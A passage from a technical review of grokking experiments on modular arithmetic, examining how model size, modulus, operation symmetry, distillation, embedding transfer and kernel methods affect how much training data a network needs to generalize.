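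They also suspect that their simplified training setup, which had little regularization and only one task, contributed to larger networks' poor results. Extra size did not always hurt, since the highest accuracies in their size comparison came from large networks with plenty of data.

Differences in implementation can matter as much as model size, even on the same task. Zhu and colleagues trained an addition network with a hidden size of 128 that generalized from 2,000 pairs in about 3,500 steps. Nanda and colleagues trained a similar transformer that did not generalize from 2,554 pairs in 40,000 steps. Someone comparing model sizes across papers could therefore easily mistake a difference in training for an effect of size.

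### A map of model size and data

Huang and colleagues combine their results in a map with model size on one axis and training-set size on the other. One curve shows how many examples a network can memorize, and it rises with model size. They measured this by training networks on the whole table with random answers. The other curve shows the critical training-set size, which falls as networks get larger. The two curves cross and divide the map into regions:

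- Progression: the training set is too large for the network to memorize.
- Memorization: the network can memorize the training set, but the set is below the critical size.
- Grokking: the network can memorize the training set, and the set is above the critical size.
- Semi-grokking: the training set is close to the critical size. This region spans about 1,000 examples.

In progression, the network memorizes some of its training pairs and then starts to generalize, which raises its training and test accuracy together. With a hidden size of 8 and 3,000 training pairs, this happened with some seeds but not others. The parameter norm rose during progression but fell during grokking. Huang and colleagues explain that a network in progression still has training errors, which it can reduce by learning the rule, whereas in grokking weight decay pushes the network to generalize.

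The map predicts that a larger network can do worse when the training set is small, because a network can be large enough to memorize the whole training set but still too small to grok. With 2,600 training pairs, test accuracy first rose with size, fell to zero at hidden sizes from 24 to 40, and then rose again. This pattern is called double descent because the test error falls twice. With 3,000 pairs, accuracy only dipped at hidden sizes from 28 to 36, and with 4,000 or 5,000 it rose steadily. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* had earlier proposed that increasing model size can produce the same kinds of change as training for longer.

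Huang and colleagues tested the map with a harder rule, (a + b)² modulo 113, which should raise the critical training-set size without changing how many pairs a network can memorize, since the order of a and b still doesn't matter. With 3,000 pairs, test accuracy now fell all the way to zero at a hidden size of 24, as the map predicts. But the falling curve was measured over only a twofold range of hidden sizes, and Varma and colleagues' theory does not predict how the critical size should change with model size.

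The size a network needs also depends on what else it must learn. When Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 addition pairs with at least 3,000 subtraction pairs that had random answers, generalization on addition required a network about 1,570 times larger. Weight decay can't replace the memorized subtraction answers with a rule, because no rule produces them. Huang and colleagues suggest that a network generalizes on addition only when it has ample spare capacity.

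### Why room to memorize is not enough

In *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*, Song and Ye found that grokking starts only in networks larger than the minimum size needed to memorize the training set. The map places the start at that minimum size, given enough data. A later version of their work, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok*, describes the experiments in detail. Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers on half of the modular division table for each of ten primes from 97 to 139, with ten seeds per model size and a limit of 5,000 epochs.

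Networks trained on random answers could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. At p = 107, the training set has 5,671 pairs. Storing a random answer takes about 6.8 bits, so storing all of them should take about 49,000 parameters. Yet at least one of ten networks with about 137,000 parameters generalized without a delay. With about 145,000 parameters, all ten had a delay.

Song and Ye explain this by comparing two times:

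- The memorization timescale is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% training accuracy on random answers, using a dataset with as many examples as the division training set.
- The generalization timescale is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99% test accuracy on division.

A network with barely enough capacity to memorize its training set memorizes very slowly. It learns the rule first, and the rule also gives it the training answers. Grokking requires the network to memorize the training set faster than it learns the rule.

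Both timescales fall as networks grow, but memorization speeds up faster. The fitted formulas are

T_gen ∝ p^−0.45 P^−1.11 and T_mem ∝ e^(15.5 f),

where P is the number of parameters and f is the share of the network's storage capacity that the training set would fill. For p = 113, they give roughly these times:

| Parameters | Share of capacity filled | Epochs to memorize | Epochs to generalize |
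|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 37% | 880 | 170 |
| 200,000 | 28% | 210 | 120 |
| 250,000 | 22% | 90 | 96 |

The formulas therefore predict that delays begin just below 250,000 parameters, but in the experiment all ten networks with about 138,000 parameters already had a delay. Across the ten primes, delays typically began at a size 32% below the one where the measured timescales crossed. One likely reason is that random answers are harder to fit than real ones, because a network that has partly learned the rule gets some of the real training answers right.

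Song and Ye count any delay as grokking, even a single epoch. At p = 107, an epoch is only 12 steps, so a one-epoch delay would count as comprehension under Liu and colleagues' cutoff of 1,000 steps. The measured times also depend on dropout, which was active when Song and Ye scored training accuracy but not when they scored test accuracy. With dropout off for both, the memorization timescale was two to fourteen times shorter.

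The storage estimate also makes it unlikely that the dip in Huang and colleagues' map explains the IMDB result. Even with a hidden size of 16, a vocabulary of about 30,000 words gives Zhu and colleagues' network about 480,000 embedding parameters. At 0.785 bits each, these could store about 377,000 bits, while the reviews have only about 21,000 one-bit labels. The estimate comes from a different kind of transformer, but the margin is large.

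### What a fixed fraction leaves untested

Song and Ye kept the training fraction at half the table, well above the point at which most networks stop generalizing, so they found the border between comprehension and grokking. The critical training-set size is the border between grokking and memorization. Finding it would require reducing the data at each model size until the networks no longer generalized. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok* includes runs with training fractions from 30% to 70%, but it uses them to find the smallest model that groks at each fraction.

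The two borders may move in opposite directions as networks grow. At p = 197, delays in all five seeds first appeared at the following sizes:

| Training fraction | Parameters at which delays begin |
|---|---|
| 25% | 107,000 |
| 30% | 214,000 |
| 40% | 759,000 |

With half the table, no network size had a delay in all ten seeds. A larger network therefore needs more data to generalize without a delay, because it can memorize a larger training set quickly. But larger networks also generalized in fewer epochs on half the table. If that also holds near the critical training-set size, larger networks would need less data to generalize within a fixed number of epochs, as Huang and colleagues found.

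Song and Ye's formulas also predict that above a modulus of about 168, no network will consistently grok on half the table. At p = 193, 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tested had a delay in all ten seeds, although a few did at 173, 181 and 191. This fits Tian and colleagues' finding that memorization outcomes disappear as the table grows.

### Size or tuning?

Changing a network's size can also change which training settings work. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* shows this for networks without attention, trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 97. These are the results with one activation function, GELU:

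| Hidden layers | Width | Learning rate | Weight decay | Runs that grokked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 4 of 5 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0 of 5 |
| 4 | 512 | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 5 of 5 |
| 8, with skip connections | 512 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 3 of 5 |

Greater depth doesn't always prevent grokking, although the top two rows alone suggest that it does. A four-layer network grokked every time with a larger width, a higher learning rate and weaker decay. All three changed at once, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

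The study gives two explanations for the failures at width 256. The networks may have become stuck in a memorized solution, or weight decay may have been too strong for them to memorize at all. The second explanation fits better because none of these networks reached 99% training accuracy. Some four-layer networks of the same width grokked with other activation functions (two of five with ReLU and three of five with tanh), so the failures with GELU don't show that the network was too small.

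Tuning can mislead too if it relies on only a few seeds. For the study's transformer, a weight decay of 5 looked best, with an average delay of 24,000 steps over three seeds. In a repeat with five seeds, the average was 50,800 steps, the same as in an earlier five-seed test with a decay of 1. The networks without attention had an average delay of 26,800 steps at their best settings. The transformer's delays varied so much between seeds that five runs give only a rough estimate of the difference between it and these networks.

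The study also suggests that width determines the weight norm at which a network groks. The root-mean-square weight, a typical size for a single weight, was about 0.07 in a two-layer network of width 256 and about 0.02 in networks of width 512. But the wider networks have many more weights, so the total norm, which matters for circuit efficiency, differs much less. Calculated from the published dimensions, it is about 30 for the two-layer network and 24 for a four-layer network of width 512. Because each configuration was run only once and the networks differ in depth, this comparison can't show whether a larger network needs less norm to compute the rule.

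### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would vary model size on one task, such as addition modulo 113. The sizes would cover a wider range than Huang and colleagues used, for example hidden sizes from 32 to 512. The experimenter would tune the learning rate, weight decay and initial weight scale separately for each size. The final runs should use new seeds, because some settings may do well in tuning only by luck.

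Ten seeds per combination of model size and training-set size would show only large differences. Ootani estimates that a success rate measured with ten seeds has a margin of error of about 15 to 30 percentage points, and uses 30-seed experiments for closer comparisons.

The runs would also have to continue until the networks stopped changing, which could take millions of epochs near the threshold. Repeating Varma and colleagues' retraining test with grokked networks of each size would be faster. If networks of every size lost the rule at the same number of examples, but larger networks trained from scratch still needed fewer examples to learn it within 100,000 steps, size would probably affect only the speed of learning. If larger networks kept the rule on subsets too small for smaller networks to keep it, size would also affect which solution training favors, as results from a solvable model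 of two-layer networks suggest it can.

Repeating the addition experiment with Zhu and colleagues' large initial weights and weak decay would help explain the IMDB result. If larger networks then needed more data, those settings would be the likely cause. If they still needed less, the cause would more likely be the task or the 80% cutoff.

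## Experiments on the modulus and the operation

How much data a network needs also depends on the rule it has to learn. Experiments can vary the rule by changing the operation at a fixed modulus, which keeps the table about the same size, or by changing the modulus, which also changes the table's size.

### Symmetric and asymmetric operations

Power and colleagues' data-efficiency curves, described earlier, cover about a dozen operations, most of them modulo 97. Operations that looked more complicated or less symmetrical generally needed more data. The table pairs three symmetric operations with closely related asymmetric ones, which tended to need more.

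| Symmetric | Asymmetric relative | Renaming that turns the first into the second |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | x − y | y becomes −y |
| x · y | x / y | y becomes 1/y |
| x² + xy + y² | x² + xy + y² + x | x becomes x + 33, y becomes y + 32, and 65 is subtracted from the answer |

Each asymmetric operation is its symmetric relative with the symbols renamed (last column), though division also leaves out y = 0. Both versions should be equally hard for a network with separate embeddings for the first and second operand, because its training doesn't depend on how the symbols are named. But Power and colleagues' transformer used the same symbol for a residue in either position, so it could learn to ignore order in x + y and had no equally simple shortcut for x − y. This supports their suspicion that the advantage of symmetric operations depends partly on the architecture.

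Tian and colleagues tested the role of swapped pairs, (a, b) and (b, a), by controlling how they were split between training and test data. When both orders always went to the same set, grokking disappeared. It gradually returned as the researchers kept fewer of these pairs together. With half the table for training, a random training set includes at least one order of about 75% of the unordered pairs. Keeping swapped pairs together lowers this to 50% with the same number of training examples.

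Subtraction and division needed about the same amount of data, as Power and colleagues expected. Modulo a prime, every nonzero residue is a power of a single number, called a primitive root. For example, 2 is a primitive root modulo 5, since 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4 and 2³ = 3. Dividing two residues subtracts their exponents, so 3/4 has the exponent 3 − 2 = 1 and the answer is 2. Division modulo 97 is therefore subtraction modulo 96 with the numbers relabeled, plus one extra row for x = 0, where the answer is always 0.

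By the same argument, multiplication is nearly equivalent to addition, but one experiment found a large difference between them. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, trained a one-layer transformer on half of each table. At p = 97, it reached 99% test accuracy after an average of 1,686 steps on addition and 3,920 on multiplication. They attribute the difference to the richer structure of the multiplication table, but multiplication of nonzero residues has the same structure as addition modulo 96.

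Multiplication by zero might explain part of the gap. In the full table, 193 of the 9,409 products, or about 2%, are zero. A network that got all of these wrong and the rest right would score about 98%, just below the cutoff.

### A rule that the network only memorized

Power and colleagues found that their network did not generalize on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within 100,000 steps at any training fraction up to 95% (about 8,939 of the 9,409 answers). They describe the data as effectively random to such a network.

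This failure differs from one in which the network can't represent the rule. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) compares 39 modular functions, including some that its networks can't represent. For those functions, even training accuracy stays at about 1%, so more data would not help. Power and colleagues' transformer did fit its training data. Their result could mean that the transformer can't learn the general rule, or that learning it takes more than 100,000 steps.

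The formula x³ + xy² + y may be hard to learn because the term xy² ties the two operands together, so the formula can't be split into one part for x and another for y. A network can compute x² + y², which does split, with the circular method described earlier by placing each residue at the angle for its square and adding the angles. However, a rule that can't be split isn't necessarily unlearnable, since x · y can't be split either until its answers are renamed.

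Networks can still learn an irregular rule. Power and colleagues' network also generalized on an operation that divides x by y when y is odd and subtracts y from x when y is even.

### The same fraction at different moduli

An experiment that holds the training fraction fixed uses more data at a larger modulus. At 30%, the training set has 843 pairs for p = 53 and 4,839 for p = 127. Each residue also appears in more equations at the larger modulus, about 38 times as the first operand compared with 16.

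Suppose that the critical training-set size at p = 53 is 843 pairs. The prediction for p = 127 depends on how this number grows:

| Growth of the critical number | Pairs needed at p = 127 | Share of the table |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 843 | 5% |
| Proportional to p | 2,020 | 13% |
| Proportional to p log p | 2,460 | 15% |
| Proportional to p² | 4,839 | 30% |

Experiments at a fixed training fraction suggest that the critical fraction falls as the modulus grows. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) trained networks without attention on 30% of the addition table at seven moduli. At p = 61, with about 1,116 training pairs, the networks did not reach near-perfect accuracy. At p = 73, 80, 96, 101, 102 and 149, all three seeds passed 99%. If the critical fraction were the same at every modulus, the networks should have succeeded at all seven or failed at all seven, apart from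 random variation. However, this evidence rests on failure at only one modulus.

Nanda and colleagues found a similar trend with their transformer. With 30% of the table, it grokked at p = 113 but generalized immediately at p = 401, where it had about 48,240 training pairs. At p = 53, it grokked from 843 pairs, whereas at p = 113 it failed to generalize from 2,554. This suggests the number of examples needed grows with p. But the run at p = 53 used stronger weight decay, which speeds up grokking, so comparing these two runs doesn't give a reliable growth rate.

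### Delay across seven moduli

Truong and colleagues also measured how the delay changes with the modulus. They trained on half of the addition table at seven primes from 53 to 127, with seven seeds each. The table shows the averages for four of the primes. The last two columns convert steps into passes through the training set, using the batch size of 512.

| p | Steps to memorize | Steps to generalize | Delay | Passes to memorize | Passes to generalize |
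|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 250 | 2,336 | 2,086 | 91 | 852 |
| 67 | 364 | 2,079 | 1,715 | 83 | 474 |
| 97 | 736 | 1,686 | 950 | 80 | 184 |
| 127 | 1,086 | 1,671 | 585 | 69 | 106 |

The delay fell by 1,501 steps between p = 53 and p = 127, but more than half of this drop came from slower memorization. Memorization took more steps because each pass through a larger training set is longer. The number of passes needed to memorize the set fell slightly, and the number needed to generalize fell about eightfold.

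Truong and colleagues explain the shorter delay by saying that weight decay has to shrink the parameters less. The squared parameter norm at memorization fell from 5,366 at p = 53 to 3,207 at p = 127, while the squared norm after grokking rose from 188 to 428. They attribute the fall in the norm at memorization to finite network width. Later memorization could also contribute, because it gives weight decay longer to act. At p = 97, for example, the network trained with one seed memorized the training set at step 1,200 instead of 800, and its squared norm at memorization was 2,256 instead of about 3,900.

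The sweep measures delay, so it cannot locate the critical training-set size. Half the table was enough at all seven moduli, which shows only that the critical fraction was below 50% at each. The shrinking delay suggests that the larger tables were further above their thresholds, but it could have other causes. Song and Ye's main experiments on division in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok* have the same limitation, as do Tian and colleagues' phase diagrams at moduli up to 1997. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) and *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) treat the modulus like the size of a physical system, to study the transition itself rather than how much data it requires.

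The norms allow a rough prediction from the circuit-efficiency theory. Between p = 53 and p = 127, the squared norm after grokking grew roughly as p^0.94. Truong and colleagues' earlier study of the weight norm found that the norm at grokking grew as p^0.38 between p = 29 and p = 97, so its square grew as p^0.76. If memorizing one example took the same squared norm at every modulus, the training-set size at which memorizing and generalizing need equal norm would also grow at these rates. The critical fraction would then fall slightly faster than 1/p. Neither study tested this assumption, and memorizing an answer may well take more norm when there are more possible answers.

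### Measuring the threshold against the modulus

Yuandong Tian measured the threshold more directly by varying both the modulus p and the training fraction. The networks had two layers and 2,048 hidden units, and the results were averaged over 20 seeds. The training fraction needed for generalization fell roughly as log p / p, so the number of examples needed grew roughly as p log p.

The pattern appeared for both prime and composite moduli. It also appeared for product groups, in which each element consists of residues that are added separately, such as one modulo 4 and another modulo 7.

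This is the strongest experimental evidence on how the critical number of examples changes with p. It supports growth much slower than p², but the exact formula is less certain. Tian compares the results with a predicted curve drawn over the plots, and several formulas would look similar over a modest range of moduli. From p = 53 to p = 127, p log p grows by a factor of 2.9 and p by a factor of 2.4, so telling them apart would require measuring thresholds to within about 20%.

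The scaling experiment also used a single learning rate and weight decay strength, and other settings could shift the threshold. In separate runs at p = 127 with 20% of the table used for training, networks learned the rule at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but not at 0.005. If the best learning rate changes with the modulus, using the same rate for every modulus could account for some of the measured trend.

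### Larger moduli with a fixed set of inputs

Ootani found that the critical fraction rose with the modulus, which at first seems to contradict these results. Ootani used the transformer described earlier, which has about 12,000 parameters. Each task took four digits from 0 to 9 as inputs, so there were 10,000 possible combinations whatever the modulus. The table shows how many runs generalized at each training fraction (Ootani's term is "coverage").

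| Task | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a·b + c·d) modulo 7 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| (a·b + c·d) modulo 9 | – | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| (a·b + c·d) modulo 10 | – | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| (a + b)·(c + d) modulo 10 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Ootani places the transition at about 5–10% for moduli 7 and 9 and at 20–40% for modulus 10. The 5% lower bound is uncertain for modulus 9 because the table has no 5% runs for it.

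A follow-up with ten seeds per setting found that, near the transition, changing the modulus mattered much more than changing the formula. With 2,000 training examples, all runs modulo 8 generalized on both formulas, but modulo 10, as reported earlier, only three of ten runs generalized on one formula and four of ten on the other. With 3,000 examples, at least nine of ten runs generalized in every setting.

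These results are compatible with a critical fraction that falls as the modulus grows on addition tables, because the number of examples needed rises with the modulus in both cases. Ootani's set of inputs stays the same size, so the fraction rises too. A two-operand table grows as p², faster than the number of examples needed, which grows as p log p, so the fraction falls. A complete four-operand table would grow faster still, as p⁴. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) shows a network grokking the sum of four numbers modulo 11 from half of the 14,641 possible inputs, but a single training fraction isn't enough to locate the threshold.

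### Size or arithmetic structure?

Ootani attributes the higher threshold mainly to the number of possible answers. But the modulus also affects how many inputs are distinct. Modulo 7, the digits 0 and 7 are interchangeable, as are 1 and 8, and 2 and 9. With 10% of the inputs used for training, about 39% of the remaining inputs should have an equivalent in the training set. Modulo 10, no two digits are interchangeable, so there are no such equivalents. A network that learns which digits are interchangeable would therefore need less data at modulus 7, even if the number of answers had no effect.

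Equivalent inputs do not always help, however. In another experiment, Ootani trained networks on a·b + c with moduli from 5 to 10 and only 1,000 possible inputs. With 60% of the inputs used for training, every run generalized for moduli up to 8, half did at 9 and 30% did at 10. With 30% used for training, all ten runs generalized modulo 6, but none of the ten did modulo 5, even though about 92% of the inputs left out of training should have had an equivalent in the training set. Ootani links the anomaly to the fact that 5 divides the ten digits evenly, which gives the inputs extra structure.

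The moduli tested are too few and too small to separate the effect of size from that of arithmetic structure. Modulus 10 is larger than 7, but it also behaves differently under multiplication. Six of the seven residues modulo 7 have an inverse, a number that multiplies with them to give 1, but only four of the ten residues modulo 10 do. Comparing neighboring prime and composite moduli over a wider range would help. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* includes one such pair for addition, 101 and 102, and its networks passed 99% accuracy at both when trained on 30% of the table. Ootani's tasks involve multiplication, where having fewer inverses could matter more.

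An experiment with ordinary integers suggests that structure can matter more than size. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) trained a network on a task involving 3n + 1, with the numbers written in base 6 or base 8. In base 6, the network needed about 500 training integers to reach 90% accuracy at about the time it fitted its training data. In base 8, it needed between 4,000 and 8,000. With fewer integers, it generalized late or not at all, so these sizes mark where the delay begins rather than the minimum needed to generalize at all.

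Tripling a number involves simpler carrying in base 6 than in base 8. In base 6, the carry from each digit depends only on that digit. In base 8, the digits 2 and 5 can produce different carries depending on the carry they receive. The network needed roughly 8 to 16 times as many examples in base 8 as in base 6, although the base is only a third larger.

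## Experiments that achieve generalization with less data

In the experiments described so far, the network had to learn how the residues are related from its training pairs alone. Other experiments gave the network some of this information through another network's outputs, a ready-made embedding or a different encoding of the inputs. Some of these networks learned the rule from training sets on which similar networks without this help had failed.

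### Training on another network's probabilities

In knowledge distillation, a student network trains to reproduce a teacher network's output probabilities, called soft labels. Researchers divide the teacher's scores by a number τ, the temperature, before the softmax turns them into probabilities.

A low temperature gives nearly all the probability to the top answer, and a high one spreads it out. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, suppose the teacher uses the circular solution described earlier, with one frequency and scores ten times as large:

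| Candidate answer | Score | Probability at τ = 0.1 | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.43 |
| 1 and 3 | 3.1 each | 0.00 | 0.001 each | 0.22 each |
| 0 and 4 | −8.1 each | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.07 each |

At τ = 0.1, the soft label is nearly identical to the ordinary label, 2. At τ = 10, it also encodes that 1 and 3 are closer to 2 on the circle than 0 and 4 are. The abstract symbols given to the network don't contain this information, so the network would otherwise have to infer it from many equations.

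The number of training pairs therefore no longer measures how much information the student gets. At p = 113, an ordinary label carries at most log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so the whole table holds about 87,000 bits. A soft label has 112 free numbers (113 probabilities that must add up to 1), so 1,149 training pairs, or 9% of the table, contain almost 129,000 numbers. These numbers are far from independent, but one bit from each would exceed the information in the full table of ordinary labels.

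Soft labels can even carry information about examples outside the student's training set. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained teachers to memorize random answers, so there was no rule to learn. Students trained on soft labels for only some of the examples could still predict many of the teacher's other answers, and in some settings all of them.

### A teacher with a different modulus

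In *When Data Falls Short*, the teacher model was a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition or subtraction modulo 113 from 35% of all input pairs, or about 4,470. The student models learned the same operation modulo 107. Their loss was a weighted average of the ordinary loss on the correct answers and a penalty for differing from the teacher's probabilities.

| Share of the modulo-107 table | Training pairs | Without a teacher | With a teacher |
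|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,435 | Grokked within 15,000 iterations only with weight decay | Generalized faster, with or without weight decay |
| 25% | 2,862 | Did not grok | Grokked |
| 20% | 2,290 | Did not grok within 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay | Generalized with or without weight decay, but better with it |

The paper's abstract also mentions success with 10% of the data, but that result comes from continuing to train a network that had already grokked at p = 113. Such networks learned the new modulus quickly even without a teacher. The teacher mainly helped by keeping them from forgetting the old one.

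A teacher for the wrong modulus can help because the two tables partly agree. Whenever a + b is below 107, the answer is the same for both moduli, which covers 5,778 of the student's 11,449 pairs. When a + b is 113 or more, the teacher's rule gives an answer 6 too low. It is unclear how much the students relied on this overlap. The paper takes the teacher's probabilities at the operator symbol, before the network has read the modulus, and does not report them.

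The experiment also has no control with a teacher that has only memorized its training data, and none with labels softened without a teacher. Without these controls, we can't separate the effect of the teacher's knowledge from the effect of softer targets.

The limit of 30,000 training iterations is another problem. The paper reports that its networks needed about 6,000 iterations to grok without a teacher. If that figure applies to training on 30% of the table, and the time grows by 40–50% for each percentage point of data removed, as in the S5 experiment, a network would need about 170,000 to 350,000 iterations at 20%. Distillation clearly lowered the threshold within the limit, but the students without a teacher may have run out of time.

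### A teacher that has only memorized

Behrens and Zdeborová ran one of the missing controls. They trained a one-layer transformer on 3,830 pairs at p = 113 and saved it soon after it had memorized them, when it had just started to generalize, and after it had fully generalized. Each saved version served as a teacher. The students had the same architecture and trained only on the teacher's soft labels for part of its training set.

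At τ = 10, a student of the fully generalized teacher needed only 1,149 pairs and a few epochs to generalize to the rest of the table, although this learning curve comes from a single run. Students of the two earlier versions of the teacher did no better than their teachers on pairs the teachers had not trained on, even after training five times as long. These students did recover answers that their teachers had memorized, even though the students had not been shown them.

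At τ = 0.1, the choice of teacher made no difference. Students failed to generalize from 2,681 pairs (21% of the table) but grokked with larger training sets, much as they would with ordinary labels.

Softer targets are therefore not enough unless the teacher has learned the rule, and a teacher that hasn't can hinder the student. The saving in data is also smaller than it looks, because the teacher needed all 3,830 labeled pairs to learn the rule.

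The student's success on 1,149 pairs shows that its architecture can represent the rule and that gradient descent can find it with the right targets. Training on the correct answers to those pairs might still take impractically long to learn the rule, or it might favor memorization however long it lasts.

Removing the teacher and continuing to train the student on the same pairs, with ordinary labels and weight decay, could distinguish these possibilities. If the student kept the rule, the difficulty would be in finding it. Varma and colleagues' retraining results suggest that the student would keep it, since their grokked networks mostly kept the rule on even smaller training sets at the same modulus.

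### Embeddings from a smaller network

A network's starting weights can also help it generalize. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) first train a small network until it generalizes at least partly. They then use its embedding to initialize a larger network, using a random matrix to expand the embedding to the larger size. Both networks train on the same pairs, so the method needs no extra labels.

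For addition modulo 113, a small network used four embedding values per residue. With the embedding it had learned by the time it reached 30% test accuracy, an eight-layer transformer generalized in about 1,000 epochs instead of 10,000. Total computing time, including the small network's training, fell from 393 seconds to 74. Embeddings taken before the small network started grokking did not let the larger network reach near-perfect accuracy quickly.

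These experiments show that embedding transfer shortens training, but they don't test whether it lowers the critical training-set size. All the modular arithmetic runs used 25% of the table, and the larger networks also grokked from that amount when trained from scratch.

If the time to generalize grows by 40–50% for each percentage point of data removed, a tenfold speedup could lower the threshold within a given step budget by six or seven percentage points. But the small network would also have to start generalizing from the reduced training set, so its own threshold would limit the method.

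Xu and colleagues also tried fixed embeddings, again with 25% of the table. With one-hot vectors, the network memorized first and generalized later. When they encoded each residue as sines and cosines at seven frequencies, the network fitted the training data and generalized at the same time. Encoding the residues in binary also removed the sharp delay on addition, but not on multiplication. This makes sense because binary digits reflect the numerical order of the residues, whereas the circular solution for multiplication orders them as powers of a primitive root.

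### A kernel method that groks

Is the need for data a result of how gradient descent trains a network? Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, studied a method that learns modular arithmetic without gradient descent. It builds on a kernel machine, which predicts the answer for a new input x by comparing it with every training input xᵢ:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

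Here k measures the similarity of two inputs, and the coefficients αᵢ set how much each training example contributes. An ordinary kernel machine has a fixed measure of similarity. The method in this study, the Recursive Feature Machine, improves the measure by repeating three steps:

1. Solve a system of linear equations for the coefficients that fit all the training answers exactly.
2. Calculate how strongly the outputs respond to changes in each direction of the input, using G = (1/n) Σᵢ J(xᵢ)ᵀJ(xᵢ), where n is the number of training examples and J(x) holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs.
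3. Set M to the square root of G and use it in the similarity measure, for example k(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)².

Training accuracy was 100% from the first iteration. At p = 61, test accuracy stayed near zero for about the first eight iterations and then rose sharply to 100%. Meanwhile, the part of M that links the two operands gradually became circulant, with each row repeating the one above it, shifted by one place. Neural networks that grokked the same tasks developed a similar pattern. For multiplication and division, the pattern appears only after the residues are ordered by their exponents.

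Mallinar and colleagues conclude that weight norms and circuit efficiency can't be a general explanation of grokking, because this kernel method has no neural circuits and no weight decay. That is a good argument against a universal explanation, but grokking in neural networks could still have different causes. The kernel method is also biased toward small norms, since its first step picks the function with the smallest norm, as defined by the kernel, from all those it could use to fit the training answers.

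### The kernel's threshold

On addition modulo 97, the kernel method's test accuracy rose sharply at a training fraction of about 25%, or 2,350 pairs. All the runs had converged by iteration 30, so those that failed below this fraction were not just unfinished. Here are the results for neural networks at the same modulus:

| Method | Training fraction that led to generalization | Fraction that did not | Training length |
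|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | About 25% and above | Below about 25% | 30 iterations, to convergence |
| One-layer transformer (Hu and colleagues) | 30% | 15% | 9,100 steps at 30%; 25,000 epochs at 15% |
| Four hidden layers, no attention (*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*) | 20% | None tested | Up to 400,000 steps |

The kernel method needs about as much data as the neural networks. The network in the last row trains on 20% of the ordered pairs, but it ignores operand order by design, and those pairs cover about 36% of the unordered pairs. The kernel method receives the operands separately and has to learn that order doesn't matter, so the 20% doesn't show that networks need less data.

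A sharp threshold at about this training fraction therefore does not require gradient descent. Both methods have to learn useful features from the examples, and this may be the main reason they need the data. However, a match at one modulus is limited evidence. Repeating the experiment at many moduli would show whether the kernel's threshold also grows roughly as p log p, as Yuandong Tian found for two-layer networks.

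The features changed less abruptly than the accuracy. As the training fraction rose, the test loss fell gradually and G became steadily more similar to its final form. Mallinar and colleagues suggest that the threshold may be sharp partly because they measured accuracy.

They also gave neural networks some of the missing structure directly. They multiplied the one-hot inputs by a matrix built from random circulant blocks, which in effect makes the code for each residue a shifted copy of the code for the one before it. At p = 61, networks trained with these inputs on 17.5% of the table, or about 650 pairs, reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks trained on the same fraction with plain one-hot inputs did not reach it in 3,000.

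This is a cleaner test than distillation because it adds no labels and no teacher. The random matrix encodes that the residues form a circle, but it doesn't contain the answers. With that information, 650 examples were enough for the networks to learn the rest of the rule. The result doesn't show whether a network could learn the circle from the same 650 examples, however long it trained.

### Nearly the whole table can be too little

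The choice of examples can matter more than their number. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) trained the kernel method on addition modulo 61, using every pair except the 61 doubles, such as 3 + 3. The training set contained 98% of the addition table, but the method got none of the doubles right. When they moved one random pair from the training set to the test set, test accuracy rose to 98% with one type of kernel. Another type reached 62% after they moved 100 pairs and 91% after 200.

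The original training set is symmetric, meaning that for every pair (a, b) it also contains (b, a). Removing only one of the two breaks the symmetry. When Tomàs and colleagues removed both, the symmetry remained and test accuracy stayed near zero, no matter how many pairs they removed.

The same problem arises with other symmetries of addition. For any k, replacing (a, b) with (b − k, a + k) leaves the sum unchanged, and for exactly one value of k it also leaves the pair itself unchanged. If the experimenter holds out just one pair, the training set is therefore symmetric for that k, and the kernel method gets the held-out pair wrong. With two held-out pairs, the method succeeds only if the value of k that leaves the pair unchanged is different for each.

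A random split at the usual training fractions almost never has such a symmetry, so this does not affect thresholds measured on random splits. But no number of examples short of the full table guarantees generalization for every possible training set, at least for this method.

One unmatched pair was enough for the first type of kernel. But in Tian and colleagues' experiment with swapped pairs, neural networks recovered grokking only gradually as the researchers separated more pairs.

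## A toy theory that counts constraints on the embeddings

Networks can learn from fewer examples when their inputs already encode how the residues are arranged, so much of an ordinary training set may be needed to learn that arrangement. Liu and colleagues built a theory of a small network in which the examples serve only to determine the arrangement. The critical training-set size in this theory is the smallest amount of data that fixes the arrangement, and it is easy to calculate by hand for small tables.

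The theory uses the toy network from the original phase diagrams, which learns ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to p − 1. Its decoder receives only the sum of the two embeddings, E_i + E_j, so the order of the inputs doesn't matter.

### Equations from shared answers

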